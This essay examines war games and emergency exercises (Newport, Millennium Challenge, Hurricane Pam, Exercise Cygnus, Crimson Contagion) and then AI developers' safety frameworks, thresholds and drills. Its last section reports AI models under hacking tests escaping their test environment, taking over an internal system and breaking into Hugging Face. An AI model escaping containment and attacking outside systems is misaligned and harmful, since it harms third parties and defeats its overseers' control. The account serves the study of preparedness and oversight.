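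The United States began sustained bombing in March 1965, but North Vietnam fought on and won ten years later. The panel found little evidence that the games had influenced policy, and a CIA history says that officials ignored intelligence estimates and game results that did not support bombing. They had become convinced that only their plans could prevent morale in South Vietnam from collapsing, so a warning that bombing would fail was of little use to them. The managers of Beta Co. similarly avoided their problem because they saw no acceptable way out.

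Some of the games also came too late. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* dates the game to 26–30 July 1965. The players ranked no higher than major general, and more senior officials discussed a filmed summary afterwards. On 28 July, President Lyndon Johnson announced that he was sending another 50,000 troops. In 1966, players and umpires were still arguing about when or how bombing could bring North Vietnam to negotiate.

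A single war game is weak evidence, and a government would be unwise to reverse its policy because of one. But by early 1964 several SIGMA games had already ended in ominous conclusions, according to a Hoover Institution report on a later event about the games.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command tested a new way of fighting called Rapid Decisive Operations. The exercise, which Congress had ordered, combined real troops with computer simulation. More than 13,500 people took part at 25 locations, according to the Hoover Institution's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, and the exercise cost $250 million.

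Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing side. Early in the simulation, he devastated an American fleet of 16 ships with a surprise attack. The organisers restarted the exercise under tighter rules. Van Riper said that they forbade him to use certain weapons and ordered him to reveal where some of his units were. He set out his objections that August in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon kept secret until it released part of the text in 2024.

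Much of the story comes from Van Riper and his team, who had reason to feel cheated. But according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review that the organisers had restricted the opposing side so that the Americans would win.

The restart was defensible, since thousands of troops were waiting to train and the organisers could hardly send them home after the first battle. The mistake was to treat the second run as a test. According to the encyclopaedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002*, a spokesman said that the game had validated all the major concepts, and that recommendations on doctrine, training and equipment would go to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Basing advice to the chairman on an unreliable result is arguably worse than what happened with the SIGMA games, which gave good warnings but had little influence.

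Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, write that teachers have long used the exercise as an example of how not to run a war game, and that the command's credibility never recovered. Anderson had been on Van Riper's team. The National Security Archive (2024) quotes a *Washington Post* journalist who thinks that Van Riper's findings foreshadowed the difficulties of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is loose, because weaker opponents in Iraq troubled American forces with unexpected methods but did not sink a fleet.

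### How well the Pentagon checks its games

In 2015, the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, wrote that the armed forces' ability to run war games had "atrophied", and the Pentagon put new money into the games. About five years later, an article in War on the Rocks concluded that nobody knew whether they were working.

GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) is the most thorough review since then. Officials told the auditors that they could seldom link any single game to a policy, that games do not predict the future, and that no single game should justify a major decision. Eight of the 11 combatant commands, which run American operations around the world, said they lacked the resources for the games they needed. Several organisations struggled to find people who could play an adversary convincingly.

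GAO also found that contractors who want more work have a reason to design games that please the sponsor, and that officers may avoid results that would embarrass their superiors. One command suspected that an aerospace company had used a game to promote systems it was selling.

The Pentagon accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations, but seven remain open. As of December 2025, it had given GAO no update on its promised assessment of who runs its games. The navy has done more, setting qualifications for the people who design and run games and adding a two-week introductory course in 2026. Even if the Pentagon carried out all ten recommendations, it would not learn whether games improve decisions, because none of them requires comparing decisions made with and without a game. The changes would make such research easier, however, because many game results now go unrecorded or stay in systems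 that other parts of the Pentagon can't search.

### Does the result depend on who plays?

A war game's result depends on the scenario, the rules and the players, and a single game cannot show how much each contributed. Suppose that half of all possible groups of players would escalate a particular crisis. A single game would end in either escalation or restraint, and observers could easily conclude that the crisis itself led to that result. Even if 20 separate groups played the game, the estimated share of groups that would escalate would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

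Few organisations can run a game 20 times with senior officers. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's war gaming programme, titled a 2023 article "What Wargames Really Reveal: Outcomes Matter Less Than Who Pays and Who Plays", as Sea Control's *What Wargames Reveal with Dr. Jacquelyn Schneider* notes. Her team has run a maritime crisis game as an experiment to measure how players' expertise, beliefs, gender and group dynamics affect the result. Becca Wasser, who led a war gaming laboratory, says in Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* that participants take different lessons from the same game, so analysts should always combine its results with other research.

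The players, rules and fleets in the Newport games changed from year to year, so these games were not strict repetitions either. But the fleet suffered heavy losses on its way to the Philippines under many different student commanders, which means the losses were probably not due to one bad player.

### Practice or prediction

Logel argues in an essay for the Hoover Institution that the Newport games succeeded because they gave officers "habits of mind" for making decisions under uncertainty, not because they predicted the war. This would explain how officers who had expected the wrong kind of battle could still command well. Nimitz made a similar point at the college five days before Pearl Harbor, when he said that its training helped graduates working separately make decisions that supported a common plan.

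The argument is hard to refute in this form. Supporters can credit a game with foresight if it resembles the later war, and with giving players useful practice if it doesn't. A fair test would compare officers of similar ability, only some of whom had played war games, in a crisis unlike any of the games. If the players decided no faster or better than the others, that would count against the argument. A benefit that appeared only when the crisis resembled a game would also count against it, because the game's content would then matter more than the practice. Players might even do worse if they applied old habits to a new situation.

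Newport cannot provide this test, because the navy came to choose promising officers for the college, and they might have risen anyway. Its clearest success also fits the argument poorly, because Van Auken changed the war plan by working out a fact about dry docks, which is analysis rather than practice. Spruance's case is somewhere in between. He practised making decisions, but in games that included aircraft, and the same hours spent on battleships alone would have prepared him less well for Midway. Rehearsing for a jump in AI capability should therefore bring some general benefit, but the game still needs to include the right technology.

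### Why people remember the successes

With enough games, some will resemble later events by luck. If each of the 318 recorded games at Newport had an independent 1% chance of closely matching something in a later war, about three would match on average, and the chance of at least one match would be 96% (1 − 0.99³¹⁸). The games were not independent, and the match with the Pacific war was too detailed to be pure luck. Still, a close resemblance is weak evidence until someone also counts the games that didn't match.

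Britain was the enemy in 52 of the 106 tactical games, but hardly anyone counts these as failed predictions. However, the college chose Britain partly because it had the strongest fleet to practise against.

Some games misled people. William Sims, the college's president after the First World War, used game results to argue that the Washington Naval Treaty was a bad deal for the United States. According to Friedman, he had overestimated the power of British guns, and with the right figures the American fleet did rather better. Japanese planners changed parts of the Pearl Harbor attack because of their games, but Japan's leaders did not look harder at a critical part of the Midway plan after the games held before that battle, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation. Friedman describes the game for Midway, where Japan lost four carriers, as one-sided, because the Japanese played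 through their own operation and only then asked whether anything could go wrong.

People remember war games that make good stories, including famous failures such as Midway and Millennium Challenge. A game that quietly reassured its sponsor about a bad idea rarely makes a good story, so it is more likely to be forgotten.

### What the useful games had in common

| | Newport, 1933 | SIGMA | Millennium Challenge |
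|---|---|---|---|
| **Could the opponent win?** | Yes | Yes | Only before the restart |
| **Repetition** | A Big Game every year | Several games from 1962 | One exercise, restarted once |
| **Who could act** | The chief of naval operations | Some of the players | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| **What changed** | The plan for war with Japan | Little or nothing | Unclear |

An opponent who is free to win seems essential, because otherwise the players learn only what the organisers already believed. Repeating a game helps to distinguish a flaw in the plan from a mistake by one commander. But the SIGMA games had a free opponent, repetition and powerful players, and they still did not change policy.

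The difference may be partly due to how hard it was to act on the result. In 1933 the navy was at peace and could rewrite a secret plan without publicly admitting a mistake. Johnson's officials were already fighting a war and had staked their reputations on it. The navy also had an evaluator whose job was to reach a conclusion and write it down, and a slower plan it could adopt instead. With only one clear success, nobody can tell which of these mattered most.

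The US Marine Corps is a current example of war games feeding into budget decisions. In 2019 its commandant, David Berger, made war games central to redesigning the force, according to *Five Wargames Every Force Design Process Needs* (Ambler, Nix and Reese, 2026). The Corps has since planned to cut or shrink several kinds of unit, and says that games, exercises and experiments together support its choices of what to buy and what to give up. The new force has not fought a major war, so it is too early to say whether these decisions were good.

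The navy had eight years between the 1933 game and Pearl Harbor. An organisation that loses a game about a jump in AI capability may have only months, and its leaders may by then have publicly committed to a plan. They should therefore agree before the game on what they will change if they lose.

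## Emergency exercises that were followed by real emergencies

Civil emergency planners have sometimes had much less time to prepare than the navy. In three well-documented cases, a government rehearsed a disaster and faced a similar one between 5 and 39 months later. These cases come closest to a direct test of whether rehearsal prepares an organisation for a shock, though nobody knows how the same governments would have coped without the exercises.

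All three exercises revealed serious weaknesses. Officials fixed some of them, but many were still there when the real emergency came.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In September 1998, Hurricane Georges headed for New Orleans but turned away at the last moment. Louisiana's emergency planners decided they needed a plan for a direct hit, and in August 2000 they asked FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to pay for it. Funding for an exercise arrived in March 2004. *Hurricane Katrina*, the US Senate's report on the disaster that followed, describes these events in a chapter called *Hurricane Pam*, after the exercise's fictional storm.

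Planners usually write a plan before testing it, but Louisiana's planners had only six weeks, so they held the exercise first and used it to write the plan. After FEMA found their proposal too expensive, they cut six topics, including evacuation before the storm. This was defensible because state and local plans already covered evacuation, while hardly anyone had planned for the aftermath.

In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state, local and voluntary bodies spent eight days on the Hurricane Pam exercise. In its scenario, a slow hurricane flooded New Orleans, killing 67,000 people and leaving another 200,000 to 300,000 needing evacuation afterwards. Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people the following year, but the scenario had included most of Katrina's other effects, such as overwhelmed shelters and struggling hospitals. Planners needed to know about those effects more than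 they needed an accurate death toll.

Consultants turned the discussions into a 120-page draft plan within two weeks. FEMA then postponed the next session because it could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of what it eventually spent on the project. In late July 2005, a workshop on transport agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be waiting 50 hours before a hurricane arrived. With 50 people on board, each bus would still have needed seven to ten trips to move everyone in the scenario. The participants thought they were "less than 10% done" with planning for buses and passengers. The head of emergency planning in New Orleans told them that the city had reserved buses but lacked drivers, and nobody at any level of government then arranged the buses.

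On the morning of 27 August 2005, FEMA's slides showed Katrina heading for New Orleans. The consultants rushed out a draft transport plan the same day, but fewer than 50 hours remained, and mobilising would take longer than that.

Rescue crews did use a method from the exercise. They dropped people on the nearest dry ground, where other teams were supposed to collect them and take them to medical stations. The crews saved thousands of people this way, but many then waited for days without food or water because there was no ground transport.

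The Senate's investigators concluded that the exercise improved the response, and that finishing the work earlier would have improved it far more. The head of the consulting company also said the exercise had saved lives, though she had an obvious interest in saying so. The rescue method and the missing buses are better evidence, because both can be traced from the workshop to the response.

### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

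The UK had more than three years between its main pandemic exercise and Covid-19. In October 2016, over 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that infected up to half the population. According to *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, the exercise led to 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic.

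Ministers discussed the exercise in February 2017. They agreed that officials should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for several kinds of pandemic and look at more radical ways to stop a virus spreading. A new board then drew up a work plan that left out all three. The ministers' committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018.

By June 2020, the government had completed only 8 of the 22 lessons (36%). Scotland did better, with 14 (64%) complete when the pandemic arrived. These percentages give every lesson equal weight, although some mattered more than others. The unfinished work included plans for extra capacity in social care, an issue officials had raised repeatedly.

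Several officials blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic planning. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, replied that it had also made the country "match fit", because the government had recruited about 15,000 people it could redeploy. The government had also built up stocks of medicines. Both claims may be true, but the board was already behind schedule, and Hallett concludes that it would have missed its deadline anyway.

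Even completing all 22 lessons would have left a large gap in preparedness, because Cygnus began in the seventh week of the simulated pandemic and nobody practised stopping the virus at the start. That design fitted the 2011 national strategy, which was based on the assumption that a pandemic would spread regardless and concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead.

Some of the planning for influenza was still useful. Officials had drafted an emergency bill, done some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths, and stockpiled protective equipment. The health department's most senior official told the inquiry that the country as a whole never ran out of this equipment, although some places did.

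The UK was much less prepared for controlling the spread. Public Health England, the agency responsible, had planned to test a few hundred people in an outbreak of a dangerous new disease. The UK had no system for mass contact tracing or quarantine and no plan for a lockdown. Mengesha and colleagues add that planners had not anticipated that people without symptoms would spread the virus. When Covid-19 came, ministers abandoned the 2011 strategy and improvised.

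Britain had also rehearsed for a coronavirus before Covid-19. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, health officials held Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. The imagined outbreak was small, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts, but the participants discussed quarantine, border checks and how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak. They listed 12 actions, and the health department assigned none of them to anyone. It completed some, but not the briefing paper on South Korea or the comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Local government leaders first heard of the exercise in 2022.

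### Crimson Contagion and Covid-19

In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion that simulated a new influenza virus spreading from China. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part.

HHS was supposed to lead the national response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It would have needed more than $10 billion immediately to buy vaccines and supplies, and it didn't have the money. American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and states were unsure whom to ask for help. The official in charge signed the report's covering letter on 9 December 2019. The CDC learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 30 December, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental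 Affairs Committee (2022).

GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) reports that HHS and FEMA said they had not been able to act on the exercise's findings before the pandemic. The five months between the two were too short to build a mask industry, but might have been enough to decide who would answer the states' requests.

The short notice also can't explain why older problems persisted. GAO counted 74 exercises for biological incidents between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal agency. In 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks, it found 155 problems that involved more than one department, and 106 of them concerned coordination or information. Federal and state officials described the same kinds of problem in the response to Covid-19. GAO did not check whether agencies had fixed each earlier problem, so some of the Covid-19 problems may have been new ones of the same kind.

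Years of planning had given federal agencies a pandemic plan to adapt, which was quicker than starting from nothing, though they did not issue the new version until 74 days after the first report from Wuhan. They had more trouble with tasks they had never rehearsed. The Crimson Contagion exercise did not include bringing citizens home from abroad, and when the first flight from Wuhan reached its quarantine site, officials were confused about which agency was in charge.

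### South Korea after MERS

South Korea learned from a real outbreak of MERS, which reached the country in 2015 and led the authorities to quarantine about 17,000 people. Afterwards, it built up spare beds for isolating patients and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It also changed its laws so that officials could trace contacts through phone and card records and approve new tests quickly in an emergency. South Korea detected its first cases of Covid-19 in January 2020 and was soon finding and isolating people who might be infectious.

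Hallett's account of the Korean laboratories and beds relies on written evidence from Jeremy Hunt, Britain's health secretary from 2012 to 2018. Hunt is not an expert on South Korea, but he had little to gain from praising preparations that his own department had not made. The department's most senior official agreed that South Korea's ability to contain many more cases was the main difference.

This is good evidence that prepared capacity matters, but weak evidence that exercises help, because South Korea had been through a real outbreak. An outbreak frightens voters and ministers in a way that a simulation doesn't. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, another coronavirus disease, also expanded testing quickly. The participants in Exercise Alice discussed the Korean outbreak, so British officials had the information, but they seem to have lacked a reason to put acting on it ahead of other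 work.

### Preparedness scores and Covid-19 deaths

Comparing two countries proves little, and comparing many is also difficult. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored countries on their preparedness for outbreaks. Hallett suggests that Britain's ranking may have reassured its government, which should have asked what the country was prepared for. Britain's strategy was to manage deaths instead of preventing them.

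Researchers dispute whether countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from Covid-19, and the result depends heavily on how they count. Two invented countries show why:

| Per million people | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| **Deaths officially reported** | 1,800 | 500 |
| **Actual deaths** | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| **Deaths expected without any response** | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| **Share of expected deaths prevented** | 67% | 17% |

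The low-scoring country looks much better on reported deaths because it records only one death in five. It also has a younger population, so fewer people would have died even if it had done nothing. Correcting for both shows that the high-scoring country did far better.

The corrections can also be challenged. Researchers have to estimate the missing deaths in countries that record few of them, and nobody observed how many people would have died without a response. Confounding is even harder to remove. Rich countries tend to have higher scores and better hospitals, but also more air travellers, who can bring in a virus sooner. Public trust may affect both how well a government prepares and whether people follow its advice. So even a convincing correlation would not show how many lives the preparations saved. A score for laboratories and plans also can't measure whether a government will use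 them.

### What studies of exercises measure

Most studies of health emergency exercises end long before a real emergency occurs. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (2025) reviewed 15 articles, ten of which each described and evaluated a single exercise. In one of the more thorough evaluations, researchers surveyed participants before and after an online exercise on emergencies involving children, and again one and six months later.

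These studies often report encouraging results. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* (2025) cites research in which exercises improved health workers' knowledge, confidence and teamwork. But the people who ran Exercise Cygnus also learned a good deal, and the UK still had no system for mass testing, a gap that a questionnaire about participants' knowledge would not have revealed.

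In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed and interviewed health staff who had responded to a real terrorist attack, to find out how earlier exercises had affected the response. The researchers describe the evidence on real incidents as limited. Their method also depends on staff judging what helped them, and staff may credit their training for results that were partly due to experience or luck.

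Better studies are scarce partly because major incidents are rare. If a hospital faces one every 20 years on average, the chance of one in the six months after an exercise is about 2.5%. Researchers who followed 100 such hospitals for six months could expect two or three incidents, too few for a useful comparison. They would need to follow hundreds of hospitals for years and compare those that had held exercises with similar ones that had not.

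### Three separate failures

| | Pam | Alice | Cygnus | Crimson Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time until the emergency** | 13 months | 47 months | 39 months | 5 months |
| **Important finding** | Too few buses and drivers | No plan for quarantine | Too little capacity for a severe pandemic | Unclear leadership, too few supplies |
| **What officials completed** | Under 10% of planning for buses and passengers | Some of 12 actions | 8 of 22 lessons | Nothing at HHS or FEMA |
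| **In the emergency** | Rescued people stranded | Quarantine improvised | Care homes and hospitals under great strain | Confusion and shortages |

Governments failed in three ways that need different remedies. Cygnus used the wrong scenario, because it left out the early weeks in which a country might still contain a disease. Pam used the right scenario, but officials did not arrange the buses. Alice's scenario, though much smaller in scale, was also close to what happened, but nobody was responsible for carrying out the actions it recommended.

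The third failure was that existing capacity had decayed. American homeland security officials told GAO that investment in public health had "atrophied" and that hospitals had closed in the years before Covid-19. Northern Ireland's chief medical officer thought the health service was less resilient in 2020 than in 2009. An exercise held in 2009 would have made the service look more capable than it was in 2020. Britain's lack of a test system was a different failure, because the system had never existed.

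Fixing one failure would not have been enough. If Cygnus had simulated a coronavirus from the first week of the outbreak, officials might still not have acted on its lessons, just as they had not acted on Alice's. They would still have faced the pandemic with hospitals that were full every winter, even if they had acted on every lesson from both exercises.

Better follow-up is probably the cheapest remedy. Hallett recommends that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six, an action plan that names who will do what. She also wants a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge its design. In its June 2025 update, the UK government marked as closed a related recommendation for regular public reports on preparedness, but not the recommendations on exercises and their lessons. Publishing reports makes neglect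 more embarrassing, but it can't supply drivers or laboratories. Somebody also has to check whether the capabilities themselves have decayed, as the UK's National Capabilities Assessment is meant to do.

### What carries over to AI

Exercises on AI would probably have almost the same failures of follow-up, because those failures had little to do with viruses or hurricanes. An AI exercise can also end with a list of actions that nobody is assigned to carry out, and participants who return to more urgent work.

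American states normally help each other in a disaster, but Covid-19 hit all of them at once, so few had supplies to spare. A new AI model that can break into banking software would similarly threaten many banks in the same week. The invented bank may have a contract with an emergency repair company, but 50 of its competitors may have contracts with the same company. Before relying on the contract, the bank's directors should ask how many customers the company could help at the same time.

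The comparison is less reassuring because AI changes faster than hurricanes do. A Category 3 hurricane in 2005 was much the same as one in 2004, so Pam's draft plan was still relevant 13 months later. If the trend measured by Epoch AI continued for 13 months, the best AI models would gain about 15 points on its index, three times the gain from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2. Parts of an exercise could be out of date before officials had finished acting on it. The parts most likely to last are those that don't depend on a particular model, such as who is in charge and who can spend money.

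Governments would also control less of what they need in an AI crisis. Louisiana's officials could in principle have called on public buses, but companies own the AI models and most of the computers that run them. In their small pilot, Mengesha and colleagues tended to judge that governments would be less able to improvise actions that depend on this private infrastructure. South Korea's pandemic response is a partial precedent, because the country had included private laboratories in its network before it needed them. But laboratories earn money from extra tests, whereas an AI company could lose a great deal by switching off its best model, so a government would probably need legal powers as well as contracts.

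Planners for AI also have far fewer past events to learn from. Pam's designers could draw on dozens of emergency studies and a near miss, but there have been only a few jumps in AI capability, and none has yet caused harm on the scale of Katrina. AI planners are therefore more likely to repeat the mistake made in Cygnus, which was to plan for a familiar threat instead of a new one.

Using a wider range of scenarios would help, and so would combining existing ones. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or Public Health England considered the Alice and Cygnus exercises together and asked how to stop a new disease from spreading across the whole country. If the bank has rehearsed a break-in and, separately, the loss of its main software supplier, its directors should ask what they would do if both happened on the same day. They could do this in an afternoon.

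## Scenarios, thresholds and drills at AI developers

The companies that train the most capable AI models can usually notice a jump and act on it first. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. These frameworks are policies that list dangerous AI capabilities, set thresholds for them and describe the safeguards each threshold requires.

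Two events in the summer of 2026 tested how OpenAI handles a jump in capability. In July, after its staff had failed to act on several warnings, models it was testing broke into another company's systems. In August, OpenAI found that a new model might have crossed the company's highest threshold for hacking ability, and slowed training.

### From threat scenario to safeguard

A framework starts from threat scenarios, which are chains of events that lead to catastrophe if an AI model supplies a missing step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In one of its scenarios, a model automates cyberattacks that now need skilled hackers, and defenders can't keep up.

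OpenAI uses that scenario to decide which AI capability to look for. A model reaches the "High" threshold if, for example, it can carry out a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

Testers then estimate how close a model is to a threshold. They use a version that hardly ever refuses a request and give it the best available tools, as a determined attacker would. A high score isn't conclusive, so the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, weighs the evidence, can ask for deeper tests and recommends safeguards. The company's top leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees them.

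OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model. It promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards. Policy researchers call this an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure once an AI system reaches a stated capability.

These practices have less to do with scenario planning than their vocabulary suggests. Each threat scenario describes one route to disaster, and no developer compares how its strategy would fare across several contrasting futures. The closest example is an appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026). Under it, if Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all competitors with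 such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are as good. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

In the policy's introduction, Anthropic describes a future in which competitors race ahead with weak safeguards and calls it likely enough to prepare for. The appendix has no commitment for that future. Anthropic prepared for it by dropping its promise to pause alone, though it says it would still "strongly consider" a pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

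### How the frameworks differ

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat scenarios with thresholds** | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| **Timing** | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | Tests before any release or major internal use that might cross a threshold |
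| **Margin for growth** | No fixed margin | No fixed margin, but work on safeguards starts once a model seems likely to cross |
| **Incident drills** | None promised | None in the rules on tests and safeguards |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Top leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous. This is a sensible check because it makes it harder for the company to rely on such a convenient argument.

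Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the hacking ability of its Mythos Preview alarmed financial regulators in April. Anthropic can still discuss such risks in its reports, but no threshold triggers safeguards against them.

Google DeepMind's framework deals more directly with capability growth between tests. Its 2025 version describes "early warning" tests with an alert threshold, meant to show when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. This approach is sound if the developer can estimate how fast the model will improve, which is hardest just before a jump.

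### Fewer numbers and fewer promises

Anthropic once had a numerical margin. Its 2023 policy called for tests whenever a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer below the threshold. If a model's abilities grow smoothly with effective compute, a model that needs six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold cannot cross it before the next test, which comes after at most a fourfold increase and so leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare.

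After a year, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed tests (Anthropic, 2026). In its account of the policy's history, the company admits that its latest tests in 2024 were three days late and that, in one domain, they had not been designed to establish the buffer. It judged the risk minimal because progress at the time came "more smoothly with scale", but conceded that it might need real predictions later.

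In the October 2024 version, Anthropic also promised to write procedures for emergencies, including a pause in training, and to run drills to check that it was ready. The July 2026 version contains neither promise. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, recommended a safety drill at least once a year.

Both companies also loosened their promises to hold back risky models. Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its policy turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Until it changed its rule in 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). It may now release a model rated High if the safeguards are sufficient. The old rule counted the risk left after safeguards, while the new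 levels describe what the model can do before them, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor and conclude that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

### A jump between two tests

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1 January and finds it far below every threshold. On 1 February, a new method applied after the main training run gives the model the ability to break into well-defended systems. Staff plan to start using it for their own work on 1 May. The rules would catch the jump at very different times:

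| Rule | When the developer would find out |
|---|---|
| Test every three months (Anthropic, 2023) | 1 April, after 59 days |
| Test before major internal use (OpenAI, 2025) | By 1 May, after 89 days |
| Test every six months (Anthropic, 2024) | 1 July, after 150 days |
| Extra analysis of internal models (Anthropic, 2026) | No fixed date |

The last rule gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis of a model in internal use that poses much greater risks than earlier ones. But the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the risks are much greater, not when the jump happens, and the rule covers only sabotage and automated research. For a model that Anthropic releases, the analysis is due at release.

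OpenAI can also test earlier in training if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. That helps with an expected rise in capability, but a sudden jump is, almost by definition, one that nobody has forecast. Another clause covers small updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains, but it applies only after somebody notices the gain.

Continuous monitoring doesn't depend on a schedule, so it is the best protection against this kind of surprise. But it detects only what a model does, so it would miss an ability the model never uses, such as being able to break into a bank.

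Both companies also have thresholds for acceleration that could produce a series of jumps. One of Anthropic's conditions is that the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automated research. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would then grow 81-fold, or two years of progress in one. One of OpenAI's conditions for its Critical threshold is a sustained period of several months in which each generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks. Three months at that pace would produce three new generations.

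Each company also has an earlier condition, such as a model that can replace its research staff, and Anthropic can act as soon as it *expects* progress to double. Applying these conditions takes more judgement. Anthropic has revised its definition twice since February and admits that the definition has "proven difficult to operationalize".

### Astra crosses the highest threshold

OpenAI faced a real jump in capability when internal tests of its coming model Astra showed large advances in coding and hacking. On 7 August 2026, it determined that it could not rule out that the model was Critical for cybersecurity (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

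OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as was much of the other work on Astra. OpenAI gave both Astra's results and the July break-in as reasons, so the threshold was only part of the cause. Still, no other published case shows a framework contributing to a decision that disrupted development this much.

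On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, the first model to reach that level. Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, it released Astra with stronger protections against misuse (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

The trigger worked, but OpenAI had not finished preparing the response it was supposed to start. In April 2025, the company had not specified safeguards for a Critical model and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Eleven days after the warning about Astra, it still described the revision as a future task. It had to define and install tighter security while much of its research waited. The invented bank would be in the same position if it had agreed on a trigger for moving to a backup system but had to build the system after the trigger went off.

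The framework also lets OpenAI judge when its safeguards are good enough to resume. Outsiders can see that the company paused but have no agreed standard for checking whether it resumed too soon.

An earlier case was easier because OpenAI could anticipate reaching the threshold. The company points to June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and it announced extra tests, safeguards and security controls.

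### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Tests before release protect the public only if the tests themselves are safe. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of its models with some safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

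| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **Late May** | An internal team sees a model reach the internet without permission |
| **27 June** | A security alert leads to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| **5 July** | After a second alert, staff find that models have taken over an internal system, and shut it down |
| **7 July** | Hacking tests resume |
| **8 July** | Models reach the internet again |
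| **11–13 July** | Models compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| **19 July** | A new alert starts OpenAI's investigation |
| **20 July** | OpenAI connects its models to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| **21 July** | OpenAI discloses its role |
| **25 July** | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, within two days of the alert on 19 July. But the alert came 11 days after the models reached the internet and eight days after the attack began. Hugging Face found and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

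The earlier dates point to a failure to act on warnings, although this looks like a failure of detection if measured from 8 July. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the attack, and staff traced it to the right test but let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* both emphasise these missed chances. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. It also found that the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand what the models' earlier behaviour meant.

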